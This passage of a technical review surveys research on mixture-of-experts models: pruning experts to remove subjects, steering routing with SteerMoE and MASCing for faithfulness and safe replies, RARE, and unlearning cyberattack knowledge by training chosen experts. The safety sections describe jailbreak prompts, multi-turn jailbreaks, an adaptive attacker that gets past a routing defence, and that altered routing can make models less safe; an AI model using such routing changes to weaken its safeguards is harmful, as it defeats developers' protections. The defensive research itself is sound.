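The removed experts hold only a small part of each field, though. The model kept 87% of its mathematics score and 88% of its coding score. Its science score, measured on GPQA, started 46 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the removal cut that margin by about a quarter. Monet's subject masks removed about the same share, and both selection rules left shared experts in place.

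The test for collateral damage is also narrow. The rule protects the experts that the two other fields use, and the researchers then tested those same two fields. An expert that serves mathematics, accounting and French would count as a mathematics expert, and removing it could harm accounting and French without affecting the results in the table. The researchers may also have used some of the science test questions to choose the science experts, because they tested on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the set they used for selection. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the loss there is about three problems.

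### Pruning a model to keep one subject

Most of the evidence on subjects in ordinary models comes from the opposite procedure, in which developers keep the experts that one subject needs and delete the rest so that a large model fits onto fewer graphics processors. One such method is EASY-EP, by Dong and colleagues.

1. The researchers take 25 questions from the chosen field and have the full model answer them.
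2. They run the questions and answers through the model once. For each token, they multiply the routing score of each active expert by the length of its output vector.
3. They measure how much the layer's routed experts changed the direction of the token's vector, as one minus the cosine similarity between the vector before and after. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way.)
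4. They multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 and add them up over all tokens, which gives each expert's total.
5. In each layer, they keep the 128 or 64 experts with the highest totals and delete the others.

With h for a token's vector before the experts and h′ for the vector after, expert i's total is

Iᵢ = Σ gᵢ × ‖Eᵢ(h)‖ × (1 − cos(h, h′))

Suppose one expert has a routing score of 0.6 and an output of length 1, and another has a routing score of 0.4 and an output of length 5. Their products are 0.6 and 2.0, so the second expert matters more despite its lower routing score. If the cosine similarity is 0.95, this token adds 0.03 to the first expert's total and 0.10 to the second's.

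The extra terms make a large difference. With 64 experts left, DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.8% on AIME 2024 when the researchers used the full formula and 2.7% when they used routing scores alone. Park and colleagues chose experts for removal by routing alone, as did Dong and colleagues in the removal test above, so both may have missed some of the most important experts.

Five examples were enough to identify over 90% of the top experts for coding, and 25 identified 99%. Different mathematics competitions also had more than 84% of their top experts in common. But when the researchers chose experts using mathematical pretraining text instead of the model's own worked answers, the pruned model scored only 29.3% on AIME 2024. The model evidently uses different experts to write out a solution than to process a mathematics web page. A developer who finds a subject's experts by running textbooks through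 the model might therefore miss many that it uses to answer questions.

### Performance inside and outside the kept subject

The full DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 67.2% on eight benchmarks. When the researchers removed half of its experts, choosing separately for each field which ones to keep, the average was 66.6%. Keeping a random half gave 17.4%. The next table shows how the models pruned for one field did in others. USMLE is a set of medical licensing questions, FinanceIQ tests financial knowledge, and AgentBench-OS has the model carry out tasks on a computer's operating system.

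| Field kept | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | USMLE | FinanceIQ | AgentBench-OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (unpruned) | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 82.1% | 40.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 58.2% | 3.5% |
| Coding | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% | 16.0% |
| Science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 4.2% |

The pruned models got worse in the other fields but kept some ability in most of them. The model pruned for science kept about 84% of its score in both mathematics and coding, even though half of its experts had been removed without regard to either field. The model pruned for mathematics kept 73% of its coding score, so anyone who used this method to make a mathematics-only model would get one that can still write many working programs.

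A good score on the kept subject shows that the remaining experts are sufficient for that subject, but not that they are useless for others or that the deleted experts were necessary for anything. Dong and colleagues also scored experts on all the fields together and kept the best half. That model averaged 61.5%, or 91% of the full model's score. Half of the experts can therefore handle all the tested fields fairly well, and deleting the other half does not remove any of those fields from the model.

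Low scores can also be misleading. When the researchers kept the 64 experts that ran most often, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on the medical questions. Guessing would have scored far higher on a multiple-choice test, so the model must have failed to give usable answers. We cannot tell from the score whether its medical knowledge was intact, damaged or gone. The 3.5% on AgentBench-OS calls for the same caution, because that test requires correctly formatted commands over many steps.

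DeepSeek-V3-0324 has the same size and layout as DeepSeek-R1 but does not produce long chains of reasoning. With 64 experts per layer, it kept 91% of its average score, while R1 kept 67%. The researchers suspect that pruning harmed R1's ability to write at length more than its knowledge of the fields.

To show that a subject is gone, a developer would have to test for it in several ways. They could compare the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers, which works even if the model can no longer write a coherent reply. They could also train a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to see whether it can still pick out the correct answer. Deleting an equally large random set of experts would show how much of the loss comes from general damage, and fine-tuning would show how quickly the subject returns. Since the aim is removal, the developer should choose which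 experts to delete based on what the unwanted subject needs, then test every other subject, including those not used to choose the experts.

### Factual errors in pruned biomedical models

A pruned model can also get worse at the subject it was meant to keep, in ways that ordinary benchmarks don't detect. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned four models for biomedicine. They used 128 biomedical examples to decide which experts to remove, compared six ways of scoring the experts, including EASY-EP and random choice, and removed an eighth of the experts at a time.

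Biomedical performance generally held up until about half of the experts were gone, but general ability began to fall at once. GPT-OSS-20B lost 32.4% of its general performance when one expert in eight was removed. A second experiment, on Qwen3.6-35B, suggests that this pattern does not reflect a clean separation of biomedicine from everything else. When the researchers added general examples to the biomedical ones and again removed half of the experts, the general score rose from 0.69 to 0.92, while the biomedical scores fell by less than 0.01. The remaining experts could support both, so pruning for biomedicine alone had damaged general ability because the selection ignored it, not because the two competed for experts.

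Random pruning shows how much duplication a model can contain. When the researchers deleted a random half of the experts in each layer, Qwen3.6, which has 256 per layer, lost 18.8% of its performance on biomedical writing tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 larger experts per layer, lost 75.1%. In a model like Qwen3.6, a mask that misses even half of the experts relevant to a subject might leave most of the model's knowledge of that subject usable. The number of experts doesn't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 also has 256 per layer and collapsed under random pruning.

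The researchers also had three language models judge whether the pruned models' summaries of medical papers were faithful to their sources. With half of its experts removed, GPT-OSS-20B kept 96.9% of its score on biomedical writing tasks, but its rate of unfaithful summaries on one dataset was 17.3%, compared with 10.5% with three eighths removed. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the rate rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, while ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, fell only from 0.148 to 0.137.

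Heavier pruning can make a model look more reliable than it is. When the researchers removed three quarters of Qwen3.6's experts, its average summary shrank from 205 words to 97. The shorter summaries seemed to contain fewer invented claims than the original model's when the two were compared side by side, because they contained fewer claims of any kind. Judged on their own, 17.9% of them were unfaithful, up from 11.9% with half of the experts removed.

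Some errors appeared with much less pruning. A Qwen3 model with a quarter of its experts removed changed a measurement from nanograms to milligrams per millilitre, a millionfold error, and two of the three judging models missed it. The judging models agreed with human reviewers no better than chance on lightly pruned models, although that comparison covered only eight summaries. The rate of small errors is therefore uncertain.

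### Removal below the level of the expert

If experts mix tasks and subjects, a smaller unit might separate them better. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual neurons inside experts, calling these neurons intermediate dimensions. Qwen1.5-MoE has about 1.35 million of them in its routed experts. The researchers scored each neuron's importance by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct text over examples, which approximates Fisher information. A high score means that a small change to the neuron's weights would change the model's predictions a lot.

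They ranked the neurons on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and switched off the top 12. They also ranked neurons separately for eight tasks and removed those in the top half for all eight, or the bottom half for all eight.

| Neurons removed | GSM8K | MATH | Code | General reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.0% | 28.6% | 30.7% | 59.8% |
| Top 12 for GSM8K | 0.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 56.7% |
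| Bottom half for every task | 31.2% | 8.7% | 28.5% | 31.2% | 61.1% |
| Top half for every task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Switching off fewer than one neuron in 100,000 destroyed the model's mathematical ability and left its factual knowledge nearly intact. But its code score also fell by 63%, and its general reasoning declined, which suggests that these neurons are not specific to arithmetic. Selectivity is about 11 if collateral loss is measured only on the knowledge tests, but below 4 if code and reasoning are included.

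He and colleagues trace the failure to attention. Language models tend to direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which helps keep long outputs stable. Without the 12 neurons, that share fell by about 70% in the middle layers, and the model produced garbled or repetitive text. A multiple-choice question needs only one token in reply, so the damage hardly affected scores on the knowledge tests. The ten GSM8K answers that still counted as correct did so only because the right digits happened to appear in the output. The 12 neurons therefore support writing at length, which mathematics problems happen to require.

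This complicates experiments that mask whole experts, because an expert containing one of these neurons would look like a mathematics expert when the masked model was tested on GSM8K and MMLU. Before concluding that an expert holds a subject, researchers should check that the masked model can still write a long, coherent answer about a different subject.

The same paper compares experts and neurons as units for compression. The researchers used examples from the field under test to rank both by Fisher importance, then removed half of either the experts or the neurons. The table gives average scores over nine general benchmarks for the first two models and over six difficult mathematics and science benchmarks for the last two.

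| Model | Full model | Half of the experts removed | Half of the neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 43.3% | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| OLMoE | 35.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.3% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 70.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |

In the first two models, every expert seems to contain some important neurons, so deleting whole experts does much more harm. OLMoE's GSM8K score fell from 53.2% to 6.1% after half of its experts were removed, whereas Ali and colleagues' pruned OLMoE kept 97% of its mathematics score. One possible reason is that He and colleagues rescale the remaining routing weights, which OLMoE's router was not trained for.

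In the two larger models, the choice of unit made little difference, which weakens the paper's broader claim that the expert is too coarse a unit, at least for models with many experts. The choice of ranking mattered much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 60.6% when the researchers ranked experts by Fisher importance and 1.4% when they used how often each expert ran. Both larger models also scored higher after pruning than before, so the full models had probably been losing points for reasons other than ability, such as the format of their answers.

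The most relevant result for removal comes from researchers who pruned Qwen1.5-MoE for GSM8K and also tested it in other fields. Removing half of the neurons in each expert left the GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 35.0%, but lowered the code score from 28.6% to 5.6%. Removing half of the experts lowered the code score to 5.8% and also halved the GSM8K score. Pruning neurons therefore preserved one ability while removing another, which pruning whole experts did not. The losses didn't follow subject boundaries, though. The competition mathematics score fell from 13.0% to 4.7%, while the factual-knowledge score kept more than four fifths of its value.

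Only 4.9% of the ranked parameters were in the top half for all eight tasks and 4.0% in the bottom half for all eight, so about 91% mattered more for some tasks than for others. Many of these will be near the middle of the ranking, where small differences decide which half they fall in. The rest are candidates for more selective removal. A developer could switch off the neurons that rank highly for the unwanted subject but not for other subjects. Dong and colleagues applied this rule to whole experts in DeepSeek-R1.

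## SteerMoE: changing safety and faithfulness by switching experts on and off

SteerMoE, which Fayyaz and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, changes how a model tends to behave without removing what it has learned. It raises or lowers the routing scores of chosen experts while the model runs. This made several models rely more on a supplied document and less on memory, and it made Mixtral give safe replies to more harmful requests. The gains varied widely between models, and the paper's tests for side effects were narrow.

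### Scoring experts by how often they run

The method starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one behaviour. To find experts linked to faithfulness, which means answering from a supplied document, Fayyaz and colleagues used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. One input in each pair contained the passage and the question, and the other only the question. They counted how often each expert ran on the question's tokens, which were the same in both inputs. For safety, they paired each harmful request with a refusal in one input and a harmful answer in the other, and counted over the reply's tokens.

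An expert's score is the difference between its rates of use in the two sets:

Δ = A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂

N₁ is the number of tokens in the first set, and A₁ is the number of those tokens on which the expert runs. N₂ and A₂ are the same counts for the second set. In the following invented example, each set has 10,000 tokens.

| Expert | Tokens with document | Tokens without document | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
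| A | 3,000 | 1,200 | 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 |
| B | 500 | 1,500 | 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 0.005 − 0.0001 ≈ 0.005 |

To make the model more faithful, a developer would promote expert A and suppress expert B. Expert C ran 50 times as often with the document as without it, so ranking the experts by ratio would put it first, but its counts are so small that the difference may be noise.

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the two scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using MQuake, a test in which the supplied text contradicts a known fact. Without suppression, the model followed the text in 81% of cases. Suppressing the 500 experts ranked highest by the difference score raised this to 97%. When they ranked experts by the log-odds ratio instead, the rate never exceeded 84%, and it fell to 78% with 1,000 experts suppressed.

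### Promoting and suppressing experts

At run time, the software takes the logarithm of each expert's softmax value, s = log p, which puts layers with different ranges of raw scores on a common scale. It then changes the scores of the chosen experts:

promoted expert: s = (highest s in the layer) + ε

suppressed expert: s = (lowest s in the layer) − ε

The margin ε is small, for example 0.01. The router then picks and weights experts as usual.

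In the earlier example of a layer that runs two of four experts, the softmax values were 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Promoting expert 4 lifts its value just above expert 1's, so the router picks experts 4 and 1 and expert 2 no longer runs. Because the margin is small, experts 4 and 1 each get about half of the weight, rather than expert 4 getting nearly all of it. Suppressing expert 1 has the same effect as masking it.

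Promoting an expert is riskier than suppressing one because both changes apply to every token. A promoted expert runs even on tokens it doesn't suit, whereas the router can still select any other expert when one is suppressed. In Qwen3, fluency began to fall after far fewer promotions than suppressions. Fayyaz and colleagues think load balancing during training also helps the model tolerate suppression, because it produces similar experts that can replace the suppressed ones.

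For faithfulness, SteerMoE mostly suppressed experts. For safety, it suppressed none and promoted between 5 and 20 per model. The safety gains therefore came from switching experts on, so they don't show that a model has harmful experts that a developer could usefully remove.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Five tests measured faithfulness, three of them from the FaithEval benchmark. In the first, several documents contradict each other and the model should point this out. In the second, the sentence with the answer is missing and the model should reply that the question is unanswerable. The third alters facts in the document, and the model should answer from the altered text. The other two tests, CF-TriviaQA and MQuake, also do this. MCTest, a multiple-choice test, served as a control. The table gives the percentage of correct or faithful answers before and after steering.

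| Model | Experts promoted / suppressed | Contradictory documents | Unanswerable | Altered facts | CF-TriviaQA | MQuake | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 / 500 | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 / 100 | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 / 50 | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
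| Phi-3.5-MoE | 10 / 75 | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral | 10 / 100 | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |
| OLMoE | 0 / 50 | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B gained about 11 points on average across the five tests, with no loss on the control. OLMoE gained only 3 points, partly because it already followed the text in 97% of MQuake cases.

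Mixtral had both the largest gain and the largest losses. It gained 27 points on MQuake, the improvement quoted in the paper's abstract, but lost 21 on unanswerable questions and 7 on the control. Steering changed 110 of its 256 experts, or 43%, compared with 8% of Qwen3's.

The choice of training pairs may explain the loss on unanswerable questions. The SQuAD passages always contained the answer, so some of the experts the method found may help a model extract an answer without helping it notice when an answer is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the six models improved on the same test.

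Another weakness is that the control, MCTest, tests reading comprehension, which is close to the ability that steering is meant to strengthen. The suppressed experts are those that run more when the model has no document and must answer from memory. Questions without a document would show whether suppressing these experts makes the model worse at recalling facts, but Fayyaz and colleagues didn't include any.

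SteerMoE also recommends choosing how many experts to switch on or off by trying several values and comparing task performance and fluency. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of questions for this search, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

### Steering towards safe replies

To measure safety, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and had a classifier, Llama Guard 3, label each reply as safe or unsafe. In Mixtral, promoting 20 experts raised the share of safe replies from 66% to 80% on MaliciousInstruct (100 requests), from 82% to 86% on AdvBench (500 requests), and from 74% to 77% on a third set of 100 requests. The other five models already replied safely at least 98% of the time on all three sets, so they had almost no room to improve.

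The 20-point gain reported in the abstract comes from a harder test on Qwen3, which used 60 harmful requests embedded in a jailbreak prompt (text written to get round a model's refusals). Steering raised the share of safe replies from 7% to 27%, so nearly three quarters of the replies were still unsafe.

Changing routing scores can also make a model less safe, so safe behaviour in these models depends partly on routing.

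It isn't clear what the promoted experts do. All the refusals in the training pairs came from a list of 12 stock sentences, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." In Qwen3, the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe replies. Some of these experts may help the model phrase an apology and play no part in recognising a harmful request. If so, promoting them too strongly could make the model refuse harmless requests.

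Fayyaz and colleagues checked for this with 100 harmless instructions that contain alarming verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?" Every model complied with all 100 in every setting. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a true refusal rate of up to about 3% could produce no refusals in 100 attempts. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which would miss refusals worded unusually.

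They also checked fluency by having another language model, Gemma 3, rate replies to harmless prompts from 1 to 5. Rescaled to 0–100, the average ratings stayed at 99 or 100. Gemma 3 was told to judge grammar, spelling and word choice, and to ignore accuracy and whether the reply did what the user had asked, so a fluent but wrong answer would get full marks.

Neither check covers mathematics, code or factual knowledge. Performance there could plausibly drop, because a promoted expert can displace one that the router would have picked. Mixtral runs 64 experts per token across all its layers, so the 20 promoted experts take up nearly a third of the slots on every token, although the router would sometimes have picked them anyway. In Qwen3, the 15 promoted experts take up only 4%.

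### MASCing: adjusting many experts a little

Later work measured some of these drawbacks. In April 2026, te Lintelo and colleagues released MASCing, which they have since revised. Like SteerMoE, it changes routing scores, but it chooses the changes differently.

1. The researchers record the raw routing scores of every expert, token by token, in conversations that the model handled safely and in others that led to a harmful reply.
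2. They train a small network that reads these scores in order and predicts which kind of conversation they come from.
3. They search for a set of adjustments, one per expert, that makes the network predict safe behaviour. A penalty keeps most adjustments near zero, and they delete the smallest ones.
4. They add the remaining adjustments to the model's raw scores while it processes the user's prompt. The reply's own tokens go through the ordinary router.

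For an expert with raw score z and adjustment m, the new score is

z′ = z + α × σ × m

where σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores in that layer and α sets the overall strength. If m is 0.5, σ is 2 and α is 1, the expert's score rises by 1. This is enough to make the expert run on a token for which it was already close to selection, but not on a token for which it scored far below the others. SteerMoE would force it to run on both.

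The researchers tested the defence on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, where each message looks fairly harmless. They counted a conversation as a success if the model gave no harmful reply and stayed coherent. They ran SteerMoE on the same test. The last two columns of the table show the changes in percentage points caused by MASCing. Accuracy is the average score on MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

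| Model | Success, no steering | Success, SteerMoE | Success, MASCing | Refusals of harmless prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 52.8% | 59.6% | 84.8% | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.0% | 61.2% | 88.0% | +3.2 | −3.1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 48.8% | 51.2% | 80.4% | +2.9 | −2.3 |
| Mixtral | 47.6% | 66.8% | 77.2% | +4.1 | −5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6% | 59.2% | 80.8% | +2.3 | −5.2 |
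| Qwen1.5-MoE | 51.6% | 58.0% | 87.2% | +3.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2% | 52.8% | 89.2% | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Average | 52.5% | 58.4% | 83.9% | +3.3 | −3.8 |

MASCing did much better than SteerMoE on every model. Its choice of experts and its way of steering them both seem to contribute. When te Lintelo and colleagues kept their own choice of experts but forced them to run, average success fell from 83.9% to 69.0%, still well above SteerMoE's 58.4%. However, they describe SteerMoE as setting scores to plus or minus infinity, which is harsher than the small margin in Fayyaz and colleagues' paper. If SteerMoE was also run that way, the comparison may slightly underestimate it.

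When the researchers applied the same adjustments to random experts in the same layers of Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen3, success fell slightly below that of the unsteered models, so the choice of experts matters, not just the size of the disturbance. Token order also matters. When the predicting network read the tokens in random order, its masks reached only 64.1% in Phi-3.5-MoE and 57.7% in Qwen3. SteerMoE's score counts how often an expert runs and ignores order, which may be one reason it did worse on long conversations.

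An attacker that adapts its requests can still get past MASCing. In one test, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker, rephrasing its requests in response to the model's replies. It had been told that the model used a steering mask. On three models, MASCing raised the share of harmful goals that the attacker failed to achieve from 30.7% to 74.3%, compared with 86.0% for the same models against prewritten conversations.

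The accuracy losses are modest, but they show that SteerMoE's fluency check could have missed damage. Across all the masks te Lintelo and colleagues built, accuracy usually fell least on MMLU, which needs only one answer token, and most on IFEval, which needs a long reply. Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE lost the most under the defensive mask. They run only two experts per layer, so replacing one changes half of the layer's routed computation, but replacing one in Qwen3 changes only an eighth.

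A second mask made four models less likely to give personal opinions on political questions. The share of survey questions on which they took no position rose from 31.8% to 75.4%. The share of harmless non-political questions they declined rose by 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Counting the gain in neutrality as target loss and the fall in accuracy as collateral loss gives a selectivity of about 11, although the two are different quantities.

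This result depends heavily on the mask's strength. In tuning tests on Qwen3, a strength of 0.75 had no visible effect, while 1.25 raised neutrality from 21% to 91%. At 1.5, the share of harmless questions the model declined rose by 50 percentage points, and at 2, more than a fifth of its answers were incoherent. A developer would have to find a suitable strength for each model and behaviour.

### RARE: steering without changing the routing

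SteerMoE and MASCing both assume that changing the routing is a good way to change behaviour. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should leave the router's choices alone and instead change the vectors that the chosen experts process.

Their evidence is that routing depends more on a request's topic than on how the model responds. They fed three models a refusal and a compliant reply to the same harmful request, and compared the eight most-used experts in each layer. On average, 7.9 of the eight were the same in GPT-OSS-20B, 7.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.2 in Qwen3. For refusals of two different requests, the overlap was 5.3, 5.8 and 6.7 respectively.

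This doesn't contradict the SteerMoE results. An overlap of 7.2 out of eight experts in each of Qwen3's 48 layers still leaves about 39 differences in total, and Fayyaz and colleagues promoted only 15 experts in that model. A few experts could therefore influence refusals even if most of the routing follows the topic. Zhang and colleagues note that their results don't rule out experts linked to a behaviour.

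RARE starts like ordinary representation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors to push it towards a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues first remove the part of the added vector that the router can read. With R for the router's matrix and d for the change to a token's vector, they keep only a change for which

R d = 0

so the layer's raw scores stay the same. If a router read only the first two numbers of a three-number vector, for example, RARE would change only the third. The change can still shift the routing in later layers, so the software also runs the model without steering and uses that run to correct selected later layers. It's the reverse of SteerMoE, since the same experts run but receive a different input.

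RARE raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6% across six models. The test checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than each false one. An existing steering method that doesn't protect the routing reached 42.2%.

Keeping the routing fixed is probably not the only reason for the gain. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of calculating the added vector, all with the routing fixed, and average accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 58.6%. The questions used to build the vectors and the test questions didn't overlap, but both came from TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement could reflect the way that dataset words its true answers.

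Replacing single facts with RARE had much larger side effects. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. RARE raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the new fact from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the share in which it preferred the correct answer for a neighbouring fact fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. This gain of 79.5 points and loss of 62.1 give a selectivity of only 1.3. Even with the most careful of the five calculations, the model preferred the correct answer for a neighbouring fact in only 39.5% of cases.

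Zhang and colleagues also tested general knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell by 13.3 points with SteerMoE and by 10.0 with RARE. These figures don't show how steering towards safety affects general knowledge, because the researchers steered away from safety and combined SteerMoE with another technique. They also used only 228 questions. It remains unknown how much steering towards safety with SteerMoE reduces performance in mathematics, code and knowledge.

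### Suppressing a behaviour and removing knowledge

Fayyaz and colleagues gave Qwen3 a document stating that Google developed the iPod and asked who developed it. The unsteered model answered "Apple", and the steered model answered "Google". Steering made the model rely on the document instead of on what it had learned. The model's weights still contain the correct answer, and removing the steering brings it back.

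A model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the information needed to answer it. The safety tests measure how often a model gives an unsafe reply, not whether it could produce one. The masks in te Lintelo and colleagues lowered MMLU scores by at most 4.6 points, so the masked models retained most of what that exam measures. Monet also masked toxic experts to change what a model writes while leaving its general knowledge intact.

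This is often what developers want. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's manuals needs to follow the manuals, but it also needs general knowledge to understand the questions. An assistant that avoids political opinions should still be able to explain how an election works. Removing that knowledge would make either product worse.

Steering is also limited because, as te Lintelo and colleagues point out, a mask can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows in some cases. If none of the model's experts support a safe reply, changing the routing can't create one.

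Steering, like masking, cannot keep dangerous knowledge from anyone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the steering. Testing whether the model can relearn the knowledge is not meaningful here, since steering never removed it. Removing it would require changing or deleting weights, for instance by training chosen experts to lose the knowledge. To check that it was gone, a developer would need questions that the model has no reason to refuse, because a refusal can look the same as ignorance.

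## Unlearning aimed at chosen experts

Unlike masking and steering, unlearning changes the model's weights. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed knowledge of cyberattacks by training a single expert. Qwen1.5-MoE then scored 50.1% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 33.9% when they trained all the weights until the model had forgotten a similar amount. Two methods from 2026 preserved more general ability than SEUF, but it is unclear how much of the knowledge each of the three methods erases and how much it only makes harder to reach.

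### The forget loss and the retain loss

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Training then minimises

L = L_f + λ L_r

The forget loss L_f falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The retain loss L_r is the model's ordinary prediction error on the retain set, so it rises if training damages other abilities. The number λ sets how much the retain loss counts. Four versions of this objective are common:

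- Gradient ascent increases the prediction error on the forget set and has no retain loss.
- Gradient difference also increases that error, but adds a retain loss.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the forget text less probable than it was in the original model, with a loss that levels off instead of falling without limit.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal vectors for forget text towards a random vector and keeps those for retain text close to their original values.

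Zhuang and colleagues tested all four methods on two benchmarks. The first was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. The second was RWKU, a set of questions about famous people, scored by how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, so complete forgetting scores 0%. They measured general ability with MMLU. The methods did much more damage to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite than to two models without experts, and often removed less of the target knowledge from them.

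### Why training changes which experts run

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer initially processed most of the forget set. During gradient ascent, Zhuang and colleagues saw the router replace more and more of these experts with others, while the forget loss fell. This selection shift can make the model worse at the forget set simply by sending it to experts that hold little of the relevant knowledge. Only experts that run receive updates, so training then alters the replacements, and much of the change does not reach the original experts.

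Freezing the router's weights doesn't prevent this, because the router's scores also depend on the vector it receives. In the earlier example, a layer of four experts has raw scores of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, and runs experts 1 and 2. If training in an earlier layer changes the incoming vector so that expert 2's score falls by 0.2 and expert 3's rises by 0.3, expert 3 scores 0.99 and expert 2 scores 0.90. The layer then runs experts 1 and 3, although the router's weights haven't changed.

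*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It defines routing stability as the number of experts that run both before and after unlearning, divided by the number that run at either time, averaged over the retain set. For example, if five of a layer's eight active experts stay the same and three are replaced, stability is 5/11, or 0.45. Stability was 0.43 after ordinary RMU and 0.57 with frozen routers, so about two of every eight experts still changed when the routers were frozen. Freezing the routers did not improve MMLU accuracy, which fell from about 70% in the original model to 32% with frozen routers and 35% without.

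Zhuang and colleagues measured routing on the forget set, where a shift in routing can hide knowledge that the developer wanted to remove. Zhu and colleagues measured it on the retain set, where a shift sends ordinary text to unsuitable experts.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute most of the collateral loss to training damaging unrelated experts. But they also ran gradient ascent on the routers alone, on the experts alone, and on both together, and the results suggest that this explanation is incomplete.

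| Part trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |

Training only the routers reduced both models to chance accuracy on WMDP but left the experts unchanged, so any knowledge of cyberattacks they held was still there. Both models also lost more than 20 points on MMLU. Because the experts were intact, sending ordinary text to the wrong ones is evidently enough to cause a loss that large.

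### SEUF: training one expert

SEUF limits training to the expert most involved with the forget set.

1. The researchers run at least 100,000 tokens of the forget set through the model and record every expert's routing scores.
2. They average these scores within each text and then over all texts, which gives each expert's affinity score.
3. They pick the expert with the highest affinity score in the whole model and freeze everything except that expert and its router.
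4. They apply any of the usual unlearning methods, with an extra term called the anchor loss.

With gᵢₜ for expert i's routing score on token t, Lⱼ for the length of text j and Z for the number of texts, the affinity score is

sᵢ = (1/Z) Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) Σₜ gᵢₜ

If an expert's routing scores on a four-token text are 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0, its average score for that text is 0.2. If its average on a second text is 0.4, its affinity score over the two texts is the mean of those averages, 0.3.

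The anchor loss penalises the router for routing tokens away from the chosen expert. It is the squared distance between the layer's routing scores and a target list that has 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. In the four-expert example, experts 1 and 2 have routing scores of 0.571 and 0.429, so if expert 1 is the target, the anchor loss is (0.571 − 1)² + 0.429², or about 0.37. If the router drops expert 1 and gives experts 2 and 3 scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises to 1.52.

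The anchor loss made little difference. When Zhuang and colleagues left it out in a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model still forgot everything RWKU could detect, and its MMLU score was only half a point lower. Most of SEUF's benefit therefore seems to come from training so little of the model. All the layers before the chosen expert stay the same, so its router receives the same input as before, and training cannot damage the other experts.

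The trained part makes up 0.06% of the parameters in both Qwen1.5-MoE (about 8.6 million of 14.3 billion) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table shows the WMDP results for Qwen1.5-MoE, which originally scored 41.9% on WMDP and 59.8% on MMLU.

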